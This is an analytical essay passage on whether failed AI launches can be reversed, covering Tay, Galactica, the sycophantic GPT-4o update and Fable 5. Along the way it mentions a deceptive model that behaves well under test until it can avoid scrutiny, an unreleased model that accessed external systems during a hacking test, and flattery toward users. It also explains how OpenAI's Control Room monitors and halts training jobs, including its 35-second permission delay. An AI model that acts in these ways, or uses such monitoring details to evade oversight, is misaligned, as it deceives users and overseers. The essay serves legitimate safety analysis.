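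Databases can still show that a kind of failure is possible and help researchers reconstruct how it unfolded. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) used databases and other sources to study 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. The researchers chose cases partly for having enough public documentation, so 60% is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

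Developers' lists of releases would provide a better denominator. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the update it rolled back was one of the five, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72%. These were also updates to an existing service, and a chatbot's first launch may carry a different risk.

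### Why both services were easy to switch off

The second lesson also depends on more than the fact that Microsoft and Meta took their services offline within days. This undid the launches only if little remained afterwards, and it is evidence about other systems only if those systems are similar. Screenshots of Tay's posts and copies of Galactica's weights remained. Tay and the Galactica demonstration both met five conditions that made withdrawal easy, and many AI systems do not.

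Both companies ran their services themselves, so they could switch them off, and the faults were visible almost at once. In contrast, Johnson and colleagues describe how Pittsburgh tried out a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public learned that it existed. They found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about people, who often did not know about the systems.

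O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody depended on Tay or Galactica yet, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone systems such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems embedded in a bureaucracy. When US courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much home care people received, officials had to scramble to find another way to decide.

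Microsoft and Meta were also willing to withdraw their systems. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied. Withdrawals forced by courts or government agencies took significantly longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care had been cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before reaching a settlement.

Finally, the harm was mostly offence or error. Tay's abuse hurt people, and a false scientific article from Galactica can mislead a reader, but neither system was used to decide whether anyone received care or kept a job.

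| Condition | Tay | Galactica demo | Galactica's weights | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ran the service | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fault was visible at once | Yes | Yes, to experts | Yes, to experts | No, it took days | No, and experts dispute how serious it was |
| Nobody depended on it | Yes | Yes | At first | No, but the old version could replace it | Partly |
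| The operator was willing | Yes | Yes | No, Meta left the files up | Yes | No, the government forced it |
| The harm was mostly offence or error | Yes | Yes | As far as anyone knows | Partly, since it also encouraged impulsive acts | No known harm, but officials feared cyberattacks |

Only the first condition is essential for switching a system off, and Galactica's weights don't meet it. Fable 5 met few of the other conditions, yet it was offline about nine hours after the government's first call. That is much faster than the forced withdrawals in Johnson and colleagues' study, probably because officials used an immediate export order and only one company had to obey it.

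The remaining conditions affect how long a withdrawal takes and how much disruption it causes. Shah writes that people built workflows on Fable 5 within days and then needed replacements the same week. He gives no figures, and most customers could return to Anthropic's older models. But Fable 5 was public for about as long as Galactica's demonstration, so people can come to depend on a system even if it is online only briefly. Businesses will adopt a model quickly if its maker sells it as ready for work.

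Switching a system off may also be much faster than repairing it. Shah recalls that in February 2024, within days of launch, Google stopped its Gemini image generator from making pictures of people because it had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The repair took months. If customers need the service, its operator will be under pressure to restore it before the repair is ready.

### Whether a staged release would have helped

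A staged release seems the natural precaution, and three of these systems had already gone through some kind of limited trial. Microsoft ran user studies before it opened Tay to Twitter. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small share of users. Anthropic restricted its earlier Mythos model to selected partners before it offered the closely related Fable 5 to the public. The Galactica demonstration had no such stage.

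The size of a trial limits how rare a fault it can detect. Suppose a fault affects a fraction *p* of users. The chance that *n* typical users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If none of 1,000 typical users runs into the fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 users in 1,000. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, that could still be 1.5 million people.

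Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, even when the likelihood is tiny. The highest likelihood they find rises predictably as they test more queries, so they can extend the trend to far more queries than they tested. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent just one message a week, forecasting a week of use would require about 500,000 test queries.

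This method still requires the developer to choose a behaviour to look for, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The test queries must also resemble what people will later type. Friendly testers are least useful here because they do not represent the eventual public. Microsoft could have doubled the size of its user studies without learning what a troll would dictate to Tay. Testers who work separately also cannot show what happens when thousands of users exchange methods on a message board and compete to post the worst screenshot.

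Opening Tay to fewer people on Twitter might mainly have delayed the discovery. With a hundredth of the traffic, Tay would have taken about seven weeks to produce as many posts as it did before that accidental discovery. The delay would have helped somewhat, since Tay would have published less abuse in the meantime and Microsoft's staff could have read every post. But asking a few people to make Tay say something racist would have been far more useful than a long trial with few users.

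Galactica would have benefited most from an early stage with invited scientists. For this to limit the damage, Meta would also have had to hold back the weights and be willing to delay the launch if the scientists objected.

A larger trial would probably not have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI relied partly on ratings that flattery could improve. OpenAI later planned to involve volunteer testers. Their direct comments should be more informative than ratings, although people who volunteer to test ChatGPT may like it more than most users do.

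In Fable 5's early stage, the selected partners also used a model with weaker safeguards, so their experience could reveal little about the filters that later protected the public version. Shah objects to going straight from "available to a few" to "available to everyone". An intermediate group using the model with its public safeguards, including people paid to get past them, might have found Amazon's method before the launch.

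### Severe risks

A company can rely on withdrawal in an emergency only if the fault gives some warning and the harm stops when the system is shut down. Severe risks may not meet either condition. O'Brien and colleagues use the example of someone who gets a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. The company can disable the account, but that won't contain the harm if the user has already circulated the design. Closing the model would only stop it from helping other people.

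Some failures are also too fast for people to stop. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Others may be too slow or too well hidden for anyone to notice and order a shutdown. Harm may build up gradually across an economy, or a deceptive model may detect that it is being tested and behave well until it can avoid scrutiny.

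Companies also have stronger reasons not to withdraw a widely used model. Doing so may lose them revenue, break contracts and send customers to a less cautious competitor, whereas withdrawing Tay embarrassed Microsoft but interrupted no customer's business. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. They recommend that customers keep a substitute ready and that contracts allow the developer to restrict its model.

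Even where reversal is possible, it is uncommon. Johnson and colleagues looked at deployed algorithms that were later abandoned, and found that in most cases the owner did not reconsider the decisions the algorithm had already produced. As far as they could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. British exam boards were an exception. After protests, they withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. They could do this because they knew who had received each grade and had something to replace it with. If a pathogen design were released, nobody would have a comparable list of everyone who had seen it.

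Harm can also come before a launch, when there is no public service to withdraw. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

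In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a system for stopping such research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they detect a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay arises because that software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request until it recovers.

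This is an improvement on a switch that depends on reaching the right engineer late at night. But the 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the job or a monitoring program triggers the stop. With the GPT-4o update, most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI was working out that something was wrong.

A fast stop also doesn't retrieve anything the model has already sent to another computer, or affect a copy outside the company. Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats containment, monitoring and safeguards against misuse as separate layers, starting with isolated environments during research.

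### The case for cheap early failures

Tay and Galactica may still have been useful preparation for more dangerous systems. In its 2016 apology, Microsoft argued that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums". On this view, it is better for companies to discover what they overlooked with an offensive chatbot than with a system that can attack a power grid.

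There is some evidence for this. After Tay failed in public, Microsoft first released Zo on a private messaging app. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and its response to the August 2026 incident went beyond repairing one fault. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence.

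However, companies have not learned these lessons well from one another. Meta opened Galactica to everyone six years after Tay, and Galactica's research lead later admitted that the team had released a base model without checks. Nine years after Tay, Grok posted praise for Hitler on the same social network, for about as long as Tay had been active. Microsoft made its case harder to learn from by not explaining its "critical oversight", an omission that Fortune (2016) noted.

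Companies can also learn too narrow a lesson. The safety tests that could block a GPT-4o update focused on malicious users, a sensible response to cases like Tay, but the update then failed with ordinary users. After Galactica, Meta released LLaMA without a public chatbot but lost control of the model's weights within a week.

The public record probably understates both how much companies have learned and the value of internal testing, because disasters that companies avoid rarely make the news. But learning from failure works best when the failure is visible, the damage is limited and a later system might share the cause. Although developers could learn from Tay to expect trolls, it gave them no practice in detecting a model that conceals a fault, or in withdrawing one that hospitals and power companies need.
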